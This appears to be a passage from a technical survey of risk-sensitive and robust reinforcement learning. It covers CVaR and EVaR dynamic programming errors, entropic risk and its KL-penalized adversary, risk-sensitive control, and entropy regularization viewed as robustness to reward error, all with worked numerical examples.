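Hau and colleagues also give an example that does not depend on ties. State 2 now gives a reward of 200. In state 1 the agent can choose a certain reward of 0, a moderate gamble that yields −100 or 400 with equal probability, or a riskier gamble that looks best at levels above 0.5. At α = 0.5 the dynamic program computes a value of 100 and selects a policy whose true CVaR is 0. Choosing the moderate gamble gives a CVaR of 50, but the algorithm does not select it at any α, although it is the only optimal action for α between 0.375 and 0.6875. Raising the riskier gamble's rewards can make the loss arbitrarily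 large, and variants of the example fail at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

The flaw affected a good deal of later work, including a motion planner for automated vehicles and the Bayes-adaptive planner behind the betting experiment described earlier. The betting results are still valid measurements, because they came from games the planner played, but the planner is not guaranteed to be optimal. Hau and colleagues suspect that researchers missed the problem because the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. A similar decomposition does work for optimizing value-at-risk, the threshold at the edge of the tail, because the inner problem over levels is a maximization, and the order of two maximizations can be swapped. But value-at-risk ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are.

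### The CVaR evaluation gap

Godbout and Durand asked why the dynamic program overrates the policies it returns. They define the CVaR evaluation gap of a policy as the value the dynamic program gives it minus its true CVaR. The gap is never negative for deterministic policies, and it is 0 for a policy that ignores the running level y. When the action depends on y, the gap can be nonzero because the adversary's choice of weights also changes what the agent does.

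In the three-action example, the returned policy takes the certain 0 when the level y is at most 0.5 and the riskier gamble when y is higher. If the adversary leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, y is 0.5 in state 1, so the agent takes the certain 0, and the average with state 2 is 100. But the worst reweighting of the resulting trajectories makes state 1 certain, for a return of 0. The step-by-step adversary can't reproduce this reweighting, because making state 1 certain raises y there to 1, where the policy gambles instead of taking the certain 0. The dynamic program therefore computes a value of 100 when the true worst case is 0.

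Godbout and Durand formalize this conflict by showing that the gap is 0 if and only if some worst reweighting of whole trajectories can be translated into running levels that satisfy three constraints. The levels must multiply out to the right weight for each trajectory, the factors at each step must average 1, and at each assigned level the policy must choose the action in the trajectory.

A policy that depends on y can still have no gap. If the agent takes the moderate gamble at levels of at least 0.5 and the certain 0 at lower levels, the dynamic program values the policy at 50, which is both its true CVaR and the optimum. The maximization instead selects a policy that the dynamic program overvalues at 100.

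A better search might fix that, but a second result limits every method that looks for a single policy on the pair (s, y). Chow and colleagues had claimed that one policy would be optimal for every starting α. In the same example, the best choice in state 1 is the certain 0 at α = 0.25, the moderate gamble at α = 0.5 and the riskier gamble at α = 0.75. In all three cases the worst-case weights bring the running level in state 1 to 0.5. A policy that depends only on the state and the level would have to take three different actions at the same (s, y), so no algorithm can find one that is optimal for every starting α. Godbout and Durand recommend training for one chosen α instead. They leave open whether every policy has some gap-free representation on (s, y), and their test for a gap needs the worst reweighting of whole trajectories, which means evaluating the policy's CVaR separately anyway.

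That separate evaluation helps show how far the policy could be from optimal. The optimal CVaR lies between the policy's true CVaR, which is the lower end of the range, and the dynamic program's value. Simulating the policy and averaging its worst runs estimates the lower end. In the three-action example the range runs from 0 to 100, so the designer would know that the policy may be far from optimal. If the two values nearly agree, the policy is nearly optimal for that α.

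### Extending the state by the accumulated return

Bäuerle and Ott had published a sound dynamic program in 2011, before the faulty one. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which for returns is

CVaR_α(R) = max over w of { w − (1/α) E[ (w − R)⁺ ] }.

The objective is now maximized over both the policy and the threshold w, so the order of the two maximizations does not matter. For a fixed w, the task is to minimize an ordinary expectation, the expected shortfall of the return below the target w. Besides s, the agent only needs to know how much of the target remains, so the state becomes (s, w), and after a reward r the target becomes (w − r)/γ. Unlike the running risk level, the remaining target is computed from rewards the agent has received.

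In the two-state example, take a target of 5. The safe action falls 5 short in half the runs, an average shortfall of 2.5, so its value is 5 − 2 × 2.5 = 0. The gamble falls 55 short in a fifth of the runs, an average shortfall of 11, so its value is 5 − 2 × 11 = −17. No other target gives either policy more than 0, so the method finds the correct optimum and the correct action. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same construction for learning from human feedback and notes that a deterministic policy on the extended state attains the optimum.

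The price is a larger state space. Risk levels always lie between 0 and 1, whereas accumulated returns can cover a wide range that depends on the task. There is also a difficulty with learning, which Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, describe and repair. In Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, all the feedback comes from the final shortfall, and the update itself contains no reward:

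v(s, w) ← max over a of γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′, (w − r)/γ), summed over s′.

A table that starts at zero therefore stays at zero. The correct solution is unbounded, because a higher target means a larger shortfall, and the update is certain to reach it only from a restricted class of starting guesses. Muni and colleagues add w⁺ to the value function, which gives each step a reward of

w⁺ − (w − r)⁺,

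the amount by which r reduces the current shortfall. The problem still has the same optimal policies, but the update now converges from any bounded starting table.

They also bound the error from using a grid of targets. With spacing Δ, the CVaR of the resulting policy is within γΔ / ((1 − γ)α) of the optimum. If γ = 0.95 and rewards lie between −10 and 0, for example, covering targets from −200 to 200 with 5,000 points gives a spacing of 0.08. At α = 0.05 the bound is then about 30, which is large when the worst possible return is −200. The actual error may be much smaller, but a tight guarantee far into the tail requires a fine grid. On the 3,312-state map, 5,000 targets would give about 16.6 million entries, compared with roughly 70,000 for the 21 risk levels, although each update is simpler because it needs no linear program.

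Godbout and Durand describe methods of this kind as limited to one starting risk level. That seems too pessimistic, because the table of values for all targets does not depend on α. The designer uses α only to pick the initial target. Muni and colleagues obtained policies for α from 0.01 to 1 in a single run. They tested these in a gridworld where the robot received a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. As α fell, the robot switched to a longer route with fewer craters. A version that learned from sampled transitions mostly matched the exact method, with larger differences around the α at which the preferred route changed. All the experiments used small tables of states and ran the policies in the environment they were trained on, so the results support the optimization method but do not measure protection against model error.

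### Learning from the worst runs

Large problems need neural networks, and there designers often adjust the policy directly from sampled runs. Differentiating the formula above with w at its optimal value gives the CVaR policy gradient,

−(1/α) E[ (w − R)⁺ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. The procedure runs the policy many times, estimates the threshold w, and makes the actions in runs that fell below w less likely, in proportion to the shortfall. It needs neither a transition model nor a grid.

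Runs that end above the threshold contribute nothing to the gradient, so at α = 0.05 a batch of 1,000 runs supplies only about 50 useful ones. The gradient can also vanish. Suppose failure gives −100, success gives 0, and the current policy fails 30% of the time. At α = 0.2 the threshold is −100, so every shortfall is 0 and the gradient is too, even though 70% of the runs succeeded and could have been used to improve the policy. Muni and colleagues list this "blindness to success" and the need for many samples among the known difficulties of the approach. Chow and colleagues note that gradient methods reach only a local optimum. Most of these methods also search only policies that depend on the current state, which may exclude the best policy. Giving the network the remaining target as an extra input would remove that restriction.

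Another shortcut is to learn the whole distribution of returns from each state and then take the action with the best CVaR. According to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that existing methods of this kind optimize neither static nor iterated CVaR.

These failures don't affect the equality between CVaR and a worst case, which holds however the policy was found. But finding the policy with the best CVaR takes more work than the early algorithm appeared to require. It needs either a state space perhaps thousands of times larger, or about 1/α times as many runs to get the same number of useful ones, and the second approach finds only a local optimum. Optimizing CVaR still requires no search over models during training, so it takes less work than solving a general non-rectangular robust problem, but that advantage doesn't extend to robust training in general.

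## Exponential utility and an adversary who pays for changing the model

Like CVaR, entropic risk equals a worst case over altered models, but dynamic programming can optimize it without the error that affects CVaR. CVaR lets the adversary multiply a trajectory's probability by any factor up to 1/α without penalty, whereas entropic risk lets the adversary reweight trajectories by any amount but imposes a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the nominal model.

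### The price of a worse model

Let P be the nominal distribution over trajectories and Q any alternative. The duality formula is

(1/θ) log E_P[ exp(θZ) ] = max over Q of { E_Q[Z] − (1/θ) KL(Q ‖ P) }.

To prove it, define a tilted distribution Q* that multiplies each trajectory's probability by exp(θ × cost) and rescales the results to sum to 1:

Q*(ω) = P(ω) exp(θZ(ω)) / E_P[ exp(θZ) ].

Writing out KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging gives, for every Q,

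E_Q[Z] − (1/θ) KL(Q ‖ P) = (1/θ) log E_P[ exp(θZ) ] − (1/θ) KL(Q ‖ Q*).

The last divergence is never negative and is 0 only when Q = Q*. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q*, and the payoff is exactly the entropic risk.

In the two-step chain, a disaster (two slips) costs 100 and has probability 0.01. At θ = 0.05, a disaster has weight exp(5), about 148, and every other run has weight 1. The average weight is 0.99 + 1.484 = 2.474, so the entropic risk is log(2.474)/0.05, or about 18.1. In the tilted model, the probability of disaster is 1.484/2.474, or about 0.60, and the expected cost is 60.0. Subtracting the adversary's penalty for changing the model, 2.093/0.05 = 41.9, leaves the same 18.1. A disaster probability of 0.5 or 0.7 would leave the adversary with only 17.7.

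For designers, the useful form of the result is an inequality that holds for every model Q:

E_Q[Z] ≤ entropic risk + (1/θ) KL(Q ‖ P).

CVaR gives one bound for all the models within its budget and none for the rest, whereas entropic risk gives a bound that loosens gradually as the model gets worse. Neither protects against events that the nominal model rules out. For entropic risk, this is because the divergence is infinite when such events are possible.

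### The same answer one step at a time

Entropic risk gives the same number when applied backwards through the chain. After a first slip, the remaining cost is 100 with probability 0.1, and its entropic risk is log(0.9 + 0.1 × 148.4)/0.05 = 55.1. At the start, the robot has a 0.1 probability of incurring this 55.1, which again gives an entropic risk of 18.1. CVaR rose from 5 to 25 when applied backwards in the same way.

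The reason is the chain rule for KL divergence, which Tolpin (2026) writes out for such sequences in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*. The divergence between two trajectory distributions is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories that the altered model produces. In the chain, the adversary raises the first slip probability from 0.1 to 0.636, for a divergence of 0.848. After a slip, it raises the second from 0.1 to 0.943, for a divergence of 1.958, but only 63.6% of runs get that far. The total is 0.848 + 0.636 × 1.958 = 2.093, the same as before. Because the penalties add up, the penalty for a later change does not depend on earlier changes, and there is no remaining budget to carry from state to state.

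According to *RASR*, entropic risk is the only convex risk measure with this consistency among those that depend only on the distribution of outcomes. It approaches the mean as its risk parameter goes to 0 and the worst possible outcome as the parameter goes to infinity, according to *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025). These limits are the two coherent measures that avoid the time-step problem. Between them, entropic risk is not coherent, because doubling every cost does not generally double the risk.

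The adversary also needs no memory, whereas CVaR's adversary had to treat the second trip differently depending on the first. Costs already incurred scale the weights of all continuations equally, so they cancel when the adversary chooses the next transition. For the traveller who always chooses a₁ at p = 0.6, setting θ = 1 raises the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.644 on every trip, whatever happened on earlier ones. A fixed but inaccurate simulator could have this error.

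Persistent errors also cause less trouble than they do for CVaR. Over ten trips, the entropic risk at θ = 1 is 5.23. If the true p is 0.3, the divergence is 0.184 per trip and 1.84 in all, so the bound on the expected number of visits to B is 7.07. This covers the true mean of 7, whereas CVaR at α = 0.25 did not. The entropic risk and the divergence both grow in proportion to the number of trips, so the bound continues to hold at the same θ. The designer has to include the divergence, since the entropic risk alone is also below 7.

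With discounting, the two calculations no longer agree. If the cost in the chain arrives after two steps with γ = 0.9, its discounted value is 81, and the entropic risk of the total is 8.9. Working backwards with the same θ and discounting at each step gives 13.3. The first calculation applies the full penalty to a model change at any time, although later costs count for less. The second discounts the penalty along with the costs, so late changes remain worthwhile for the adversary.

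Both versions permit dynamic programming. Keeping the entropic risk of the total requires a parameter of θγᵗ at step t, which makes the agent less cautious over time. The best action may then depend on the time as well as the state. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) credits this line of results to Chung and Sobel in 1987. The step-by-step version keeps θ constant and has an optimal policy that depends only on the state. It usually suits model error better, since an error such as a wrong friction coefficient doesn't shrink over time.

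### From linear control to soft-robust MDPs

Control engineers found the connection between risk and robustness decades before it reached reinforcement learning. In 1973, D. H. Jacobson related exponential cost criteria to deterministic games between a controller and a disturbance, for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, generalized this work and showed that the best control is still linear in the state and that, when measurements are noisy, a version of the Kalman filter estimates the state.

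A one-step example from the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* shows the mechanism. An object is at distance x from its target. A control u moves it to x − u, and Gaussian noise w with mean 0 and variance Σ then shifts it. The cost is

½ [ R u² + S (x − u + w)² ].

An ordinary controller chooses u = Sx/(S + R), which does not depend on the amount of noise. Minimizing the entropic risk gives

u = Sx / (S + R − θΣSR).

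With R, S, Σ and x all equal to 1, the ordinary control is 0.5, and it rises to 0.667 at θ = 0.5. The tilted noise distribution has mean 1/3 and variance 2, so the controller behaves as if something were pushing the object away from the target and making its motion less predictable. Whittle calls this second player the "phantom other".

H-infinity control reaches a similar design without using probabilities. It limits how much a disturbance of any shape can be amplified into error, measuring both by their energy. In the example, the cautious control guarantees

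u² + (1 − u + w)² ≤ 2w² + 2/3

for every value of w, because the two sides differ by exactly (w − 1/3)². The coefficient 2 is 1/(θΣ), so a larger θ gives a stricter limit on amplification. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, characterized all the controllers that meet a given H-infinity bound, and showed that the one maximizing a certain entropy integral is the steady-state risk-sensitive controller. That integral is a property of the controlled system's response to disturbances, and has nothing to do with randomness in the choice of action.

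Economists applied the idea to decision makers who doubt their own models. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, compare the risk-sensitive problem with a game in which a second player distorts the model and incurs a penalty for the distortion. The two problems have the same value and the same decision rule. The slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016) call the version with a fixed penalty weight multiplier preferences. Hansen and colleagues write the penalty weight as θ, so their θ is the inverse of the one here, and a large value means little fear of model error.

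They also show that the robust rule is optimal in the ordinary sense for one particular distorted model, so a designer can inspect that model and judge whether it is believable. In their continuous-time setting, where noise acts at every instant, an adversary with a finite divergence can change the drift of the process but not its volatility. The worst model in the one-step example doubled the variance of the noise. In continuous time that error has infinite divergence, because an observer could measure the volatility from even a short stretch of data, so the guarantee does not cover it.

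Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, carried the equivalence over to discounted MDPs. Their soft-robust problem, with θ for their β, is

max over π of min over P̂ of E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + (γ/θ) KL(P̂ₜ ‖ P) ) ],

where the divergence compares the two distributions of the next state after sₜ and aₜ. The adversary wants this total to be low, so the added divergence works as a charge. Their Theorem 2 shows that the value for every stationary policy, and the optimal value, equal those of a risk-sensitive problem with the Bellman equation

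V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (γ/θ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θV(s′)) }, summed over s′.

Solving the problem requires no inner search over models, and the state does not need to include a running risk level or an accumulated return. The worst kernel is proportional to P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θV(s′)). It is the same on every visit to a state, even though the adversary may vary it over time. If the penalty is instead 0 inside an uncertainty set and infinite outside it, the same theorem applies to ordinary (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs.

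For a random policy, Zhang and colleagues' definition averages over the actions first and applies the risk measure only to transitions, so the adversary cannot change the action probabilities, as it can under static CVaR. An optimal policy for their problem is deterministic in any case.

### A price or a limit

An adversary that is penalized for changing the model changes it more when it has more to gain. The table keeps θ at 0.05 and varies only the cost of two slips in the chain.

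| Cost of two slips | Nominal mean | Entropic risk | Probability of two slips in the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1 | 18.1 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 2 | 108 | 0.996 |

The simulator and its likely errors are the same in every row, yet the worst model ranges from almost nominal to one where disaster is nearly certain. A designer who changes the units of cost without rescaling θ also changes the amount of protection. Unlike α in CVaR, then, θ alone does not determine which models the policy is protected against. Penalizing the adversary for changing the model does make sense when the designer has no particular set of models in mind, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the soft problem in that case.

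A limit fixes the set in advance. The adversary may choose any Q with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ η and pays nothing. The inequality for every model supplies an upper bound on the adversary's result for each θ, and the best of these bounds is exact:

max over Q with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ η of E_Q[Z] = min over θ > 0 of { (1/θ) log E_P[ exp(θZ) ] + η/θ }.

Setting η = log(1/α) defines the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) at level α. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* recommends EVaR because it is coherent, so doubling the costs doubles the risk, and because its level is comparable to CVaR's.

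EVaR can be much larger than CVaR at the same level α when disasters are rare. If no trajectory becomes more than 1/α times as likely, the KL divergence is at most log(1/α), so the EVaR set contains the CVaR set, and it can be far larger. At α = 0.2 the limit is 1.609, which lets the adversary raise the probability of two slips from 0.01 to 0.499. EVaR is therefore 49.9 in the chain, ten times the CVaR of 5. A factor of about 50 on the disaster stays within the limit because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the reweighting factor, and the factor on all other runs is about a half.

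Limiting the adversary's total change to the model over a trajectory requires tracking an extra quantity, which penalizing the change avoids. In 2022, Ni and Lai proposed a decomposition of EVaR that tracks a risk level from step to step, like the one for CVaR. Hau and colleagues proved that this decomposition gives the wrong value even when there is only one action, so unlike the CVaR version, it cannot be relied on to evaluate a fixed policy.

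In the chain at α = 0.2, the published decomposition gives about 15.0 instead of 49.9. It requires the logarithm of the first reweighting factor, plus the divergence still available afterwards, to equal log 5 in each branch. The true limit applies only to the average over branches, so an adversary who uses little divergence in the runs without a first slip can use more in the runs with one. Hau and colleagues give a corrected version that lets the levels vary in this way, but it still fails when the agent optimizes its actions, for the same reason as with CVaR.

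A designer can soundly optimize EVaR by solving an entropic-risk problem for each of many values of θ in its formula and keeping the policy with the lowest total. The sound method for CVaR treats its threshold the same way.

Alternatively, the limit can apply separately at each step, which gives an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP. With a limit of 1.609 at both steps of the chain, the adversary raises each slip probability to 0.865, and the expected cost is 74.8. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) shows that once such a limit reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, the adversary can make any possible next state certain, and the problem becomes finding the policy with the best worst-case path. In the chain this happens at log 10, about 2.3. Beyond that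 point, the solution depends only on which transitions are possible, whatever their nominal probabilities.

### Choosing θ

One way to choose θ is by how easily data could distinguish the worst-case model from the nominal one. Hansen and colleagues point to earlier work that decided how much model error to guard against this way, considering only models that are statistically hard to tell apart from the nominal one. KL divergence suits this purpose because it is the expected log-likelihood ratio per run between the altered and nominal models when the altered model is true.

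At θ = 0.05, the worst model for the chain has a disaster probability of 0.60 and a divergence of 2.09 per run. If that model were true, a typical run would shift the odds against the nominal model by a factor of about 8, so a few real runs would be enough to show that disasters are not that frequent. At θ = 0.01, the worst model has a disaster probability of 0.027 and a divergence of 0.0097, and a hundred runs would shift the odds by a factor of only about 2.6, which is weak evidence. A designer with a hundred real runs that fit the simulator could reasonably choose a θ near 0.01, for which the entropic risk is 1.7.

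Another way is to look at how much caution worsens nominal performance. In a multi-step example in Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, raising the risk parameter from 0 to 1.25 increased the mean cost by 4.5%, from 0.320 to 0.335, and lowered the entropic risk, measured at parameter 2, from 1.06 to 0.79. Raising the parameter further to 2 reduced that risk much less, to 0.74, and increased the mean cost more, to about 0.39.

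θ also has a hard upper limit in some problems, because the expectation of the exponential can be infinite. Suppose a robot retries a task until it succeeds, each attempt costs 1 and fails with probability 0.9, and there is no discounting. Making failure certain has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or 0.105, per attempt. At any θ above 0.105, the adversary pays less than 1 per attempt to impose a cost of 1, and so gains by keeping the robot failing forever. The entropic risk is then infinite, although the mean number of attempts is only 10.

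Gaussian noise with quadratic costs has the same problem, which control theorists call neurotic breakdown. In the one-step example, the expectation is finite only for θ < 1/(SΣ), and this bound equals 1 with the numbers above. The lecture notes give a critical value of 2, where the formula for u diverges, but the expected exponential cost is already infinite for every control at θ = 1. In the multi-step problem, Stanford's slides require the matrix W⁻¹ − θP to be positive definite at each step, where W is the covariance of the noise and P describes how steeply future cost rises with the state. Above the critical θ, every policy has infinite risk, so the criterion cannot rank them.

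With discounting and bounded rewards, the expectation stays finite, but it is hard to estimate when θ is large. A hundred runs of the chain contain no disaster 37% of the time, and the estimated entropic risk is then 0. Zhang and colleagues show that the policy gradient is an average over trajectories from the worst kernel, which makes it difficult to estimate because the available data come from the nominal one. Their algorithm avoids this problem by fitting a function to exp(−θV(s′)), whose average can be estimated from nominal data, and then taking the logarithm.

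For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the amount of data has an extra factor of

( exp(θ/(1 − γ)) / θ )²

compared with ordinary learning. At γ = 0.95 this is about 3,000 for θ = 0.05 and about 2 billion for θ = 0.5. The factor is smallest at θ = 1 − γ, and Zhang and colleagues advise staying near that scale. The advice has a price in robustness. Values then lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so θV is at most 1, and the worst kernel cannot change any transition probability by more than a factor of e, about 2.7. A simulator that understates the chance of a slip tenfold is further off than that.

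Zhang and colleagues do not know whether the exponential factor is necessary, though they cite results for similar problems that suggest it is. For a hard KL limit at each step, early bounds also grew exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), but later work removed that growth. The bound by Wang and colleagues depends instead on the smallest positive transition probability, and when the KL limit is small enough, it matches the bound for ordinary reinforcement learning.

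### When the sign is reversed

Changing one sign turns the adversary into an accomplice. For a return R, the cautious criterion at θ = 1 is −log E[exp(−R)]. The optimistic one is

log E_P[ exp(R) ] = max over Q of { E_Q[R] − KL(Q ‖ P) }.

Now the change to the model raises the return. Maximizing this quantity means planning for a world that has shifted in the agent's favour.

Some methods that treat control as probabilistic inference do this. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the construction. Each step gets a yes-or-no variable for whether it was optimal, with a probability of "yes" proportional to exp(reward). The method then assumes that every answer was "yes" and infers which actions the agent probably took. With random transitions, exact inference gives the update

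Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)), summed over s′.

Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, and a gamble gives 0 or −100 with equal probability. The gamble's mean is −50, but its value in this update is log(0.5 + 0.5 exp(−100)), or about −0.69, so it ranks above the safe action. The good outcome is practically certain under the inferred model, because raising its probability from 0.5 to nearly 1 adds a penalty of only about log 2. Under the cautious criterion, the same gamble has a value of −99.3.

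The error comes from conditioning on success, which can reflect luck as well as good actions. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) lists this "optimistic inference" as a known problem of such methods, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting policies as risk-seeking. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) points out that they do not exactly match classical risk-seeking control, because the inference also replaces choosing the best action with a soft average over actions.

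Levine corrects this by holding the transition kernel fixed and inferring only the policy. The update then uses the ordinary average of V(s′), and the objective becomes expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, which is MaxEnt RL. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that a common simplification breaks this restriction. It infers the kernel separately from the path through the states, which again tilts the dynamics towards valuable next states.

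Entropy-regularized learning and inference with optimality variables agree when transitions are deterministic, because there are no random outcomes to infer, but random rewards make them differ even in a single step. Tolpin compares them on a choice between two random payoffs. Entropy-regularized learning exponentiates each action's mean reward, while inference exponentiates the realized reward and then averages. If one action gives a reward of 0.5 for certain and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, entropy-regularized learning chooses each half the time, while inference chooses the gamble 53% of the time. With the transition kernel held fixed, MaxEnt RL is neutral towards random transitions, so any protection it gives against errors in the dynamics has to come from the randomness of its actions.

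## Entropy bonuses and errors in the reward

The entropy bonus has an exact worst-case interpretation when the transition kernel is right but the reward is wrong. Designers write rewards by hand or fit them to human judgements, so errors are common, and the optimizer maximizes whatever reward they supply.

### From a penalty to an adversary

The argument uses convex conjugates. Take a single state, and let π(a) be the probability of action a. A convex penalty Ω(π) on these probabilities has the conjugate

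Ω*(Δ) = max over π of { Σ π(a) Δ(a) − Ω(π) },

where Δ(a) is a number for each action. Under mild conditions, taking the conjugate twice gives back the original penalty:

Ω(π) = max over Δ of { Σ π(a) Δ(a) − Ω*(Δ) }.

Suppose an adversary lowers the reward for each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ(a) is an increase. The first term is the policy's expected loss, and Ω*(Δ) is the adversary's penalty for the change. The penalty on the policy therefore equals the most an adversary can gain by altering the reward, after subtracting its own penalty.

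The most important case is λ KL(π ‖ π₀), a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. If π₀ is uniform over A actions, this is the entropy bonus up to a constant, because H(π) = log A − KL(π ‖ π₀). For KL penalties, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replace the payment with a limit. The adversary may make any changes that satisfy

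Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

The earlier inequality for entropic risk, with π in place of Q, π₀ in place of P and θ = 1/λ, justifies the replacement. For any permitted Δ,

Σ π(a) Δ(a) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ λ log Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 0.

The adversary thus cannot take more than λ KL(π ‖ π₀), and takes exactly that much by choosing Δ(a) = λ log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

In an MDP, the limit on reward changes applies separately in each state. Changing the rewards doesn't change which states the policy visits, so the losses add up along the trajectory, and the KL-regularized return of every policy equals its worst-case return. The set of possible rewards depends only on π₀ and λ, so every policy is evaluated over the same set, whereas CVaR evaluates different policies over different sets. Maximizing the regularized return therefore exactly solves a robust MDP with an s-rectangular reward set and a known transition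 kernel.

### Two arms worth 2 and 1

A two-armed bandit is a decision problem with one state and two actions, called arms. Suppose the rewards are 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the reference policy chooses each arm with probability 0.5. The optimal policy then chooses the arms in the ratio exp(2) to exp(1), or with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27.

| Policy | Mean reward under the nominal rewards | Worst-case reward of arm 1 | Worst-case reward of arm 2 | Guaranteed mean reward |
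|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 2.00 | 1.31 | unlimited | 1.31 |
| Optimal regularized policy | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Fair coin | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Always arm 2 | 1.00 | unlimited | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Against the optimal regularized policy, the adversary lowers arm 1 by log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and raises arm 2 by 0.62, which makes both worth 1.62. Against a policy that always chooses arm 1, the adversary can raise arm 2 by any amount, because the policy never collects that reward. The adversary can then use the whole limit to lower arm 1, by almost log 2, so the policy guarantees 2 − log 2, or 1.31. The regularized policy earns 0.27 less nominal reward than always choosing arm 1, but its guarantee is 0.31 higher.

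Brekelmans and colleagues describe the equal rewards as an indifference condition, familiar from game theory. In multi-step problems, the worst-case change to the reward for the optimal policy is Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which the action's value exceeds the regularized value of the state. They plot these changes for a gridworld in which the agent gets 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

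The adversary must always raise some reward in order to lower another. If arm 1 is really worth 1.9 and arm 2 is worth 1 as stated, the true rewards lie outside the set. A wider set gives the adversary an allowance ε:

Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ exp(ε/λ).

This lowers every policy's guarantee by ε, so the best policy stays the same. For example, if both arms are worth 1, the required allowance is 0.62. The guarantee falls to 1.00, which is what the regularized policy earns, but always choosing arm 1 would also earn 1. Randomizing helps only when the error reverses the ranking. If the true rewards are 1 for arm 1 and 2 for arm 2, the regularized policy earns 1.27 and always choosing arm 1 earns 1. The bonus therefore doesn't help a designer who expects the reward to exaggerate the best action's advantage but still rank the actions correctly.

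### Paying for the change

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, keep the adversary's payment instead of converting it into a limit, which lets them cover a wider class of objectives. They consider any concave function of the visitation distribution, meaning how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. This includes entropy bonuses, but also imitation learning, where the objective is to match an expert's visits. Their Theorem 1 states that

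maximum of the regularized objective = min over r′ of { best return under r′ + price of r′ },

where r′ is the altered reward. For the entropy penalty, measured as a KL divergence from the uniform policy, the price is λ times

max over states of { average over actions of exp((r − r′)/λ), minus 1 }.

In the bandit, if an adversary makes both arms worth 1.5, the penalty is 0.128, and the value plus the penalty is 1.628. If it makes both worth 1.7, the penalty is −0.077 and the total is 1.623. The total is lowest, at 1.620, when both arms are worth 1.620 and the penalty is 0.

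According to Theorem 2, the regularized policy is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward. The result sounds stronger than it is. With both arms worth 1.62, every policy is optimal. The same happens in longer problems with an entropy penalty, where Husain and colleagues show that the worst-case reward has the form

r′(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′.

When we add up these rewards along a trajectory, each V(s′) cancels against the next step's V(s), so the expected return is V(s₀) for every policy. The regularized policy therefore does no better than any other on these rewards, but the theorem gives it a stronger guarantee, because an adversary could push any other policy's return lower.

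Husain and colleagues also connect the same problem to Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action by making it agree with the reward plus the value of the next state. Practical versions tolerate some disagreement but penalize it. They prove that, for suitable penalties, minimizing the initial value plus this penalty gives the regularized optimum. Tolerating small disagreements therefore corresponds to allowing small errors in the reward.

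### The plain entropy bonus

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* approaches the question without a reference policy. Eysenbach and Levine set the temperature to 1, and in their Theorem 4.1 the adversary chooses a reward r̃ satisfying

E[ Σₜ log Σ exp( r(sₜ, a′) − r̃(sₜ, a′) ) ] ≤ ε, with the inner sum over actions a′.

The expectation is over the states the policy visits, so this set does depend on the policy. The adversary can make a large change in one state and compensate for it in another. According to the theorem, the worst-case return equals the MaxEnt objective for some positive ε. With the set as printed, however, equality holds at ε = 0, and a positive ε lowers the worst-case return by exactly ε.

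In the bandit at ε = 0, the constraint becomes exp(Δ(1)) + exp(Δ(2)) ≤ 1. Neither term can exceed 1, so the adversary cannot lower either reward. The MaxEnt policy is again about (0.73, 0.27), but its "worst-case" rewards are both about 2.31, above the original 2 and 1. The original rewards are not in the set, because leaving both arms unchanged gives a sum of 2. The guarantee therefore covers only rewards higher than the original ones, so it does not help a designer who fears that the reward is too generous.

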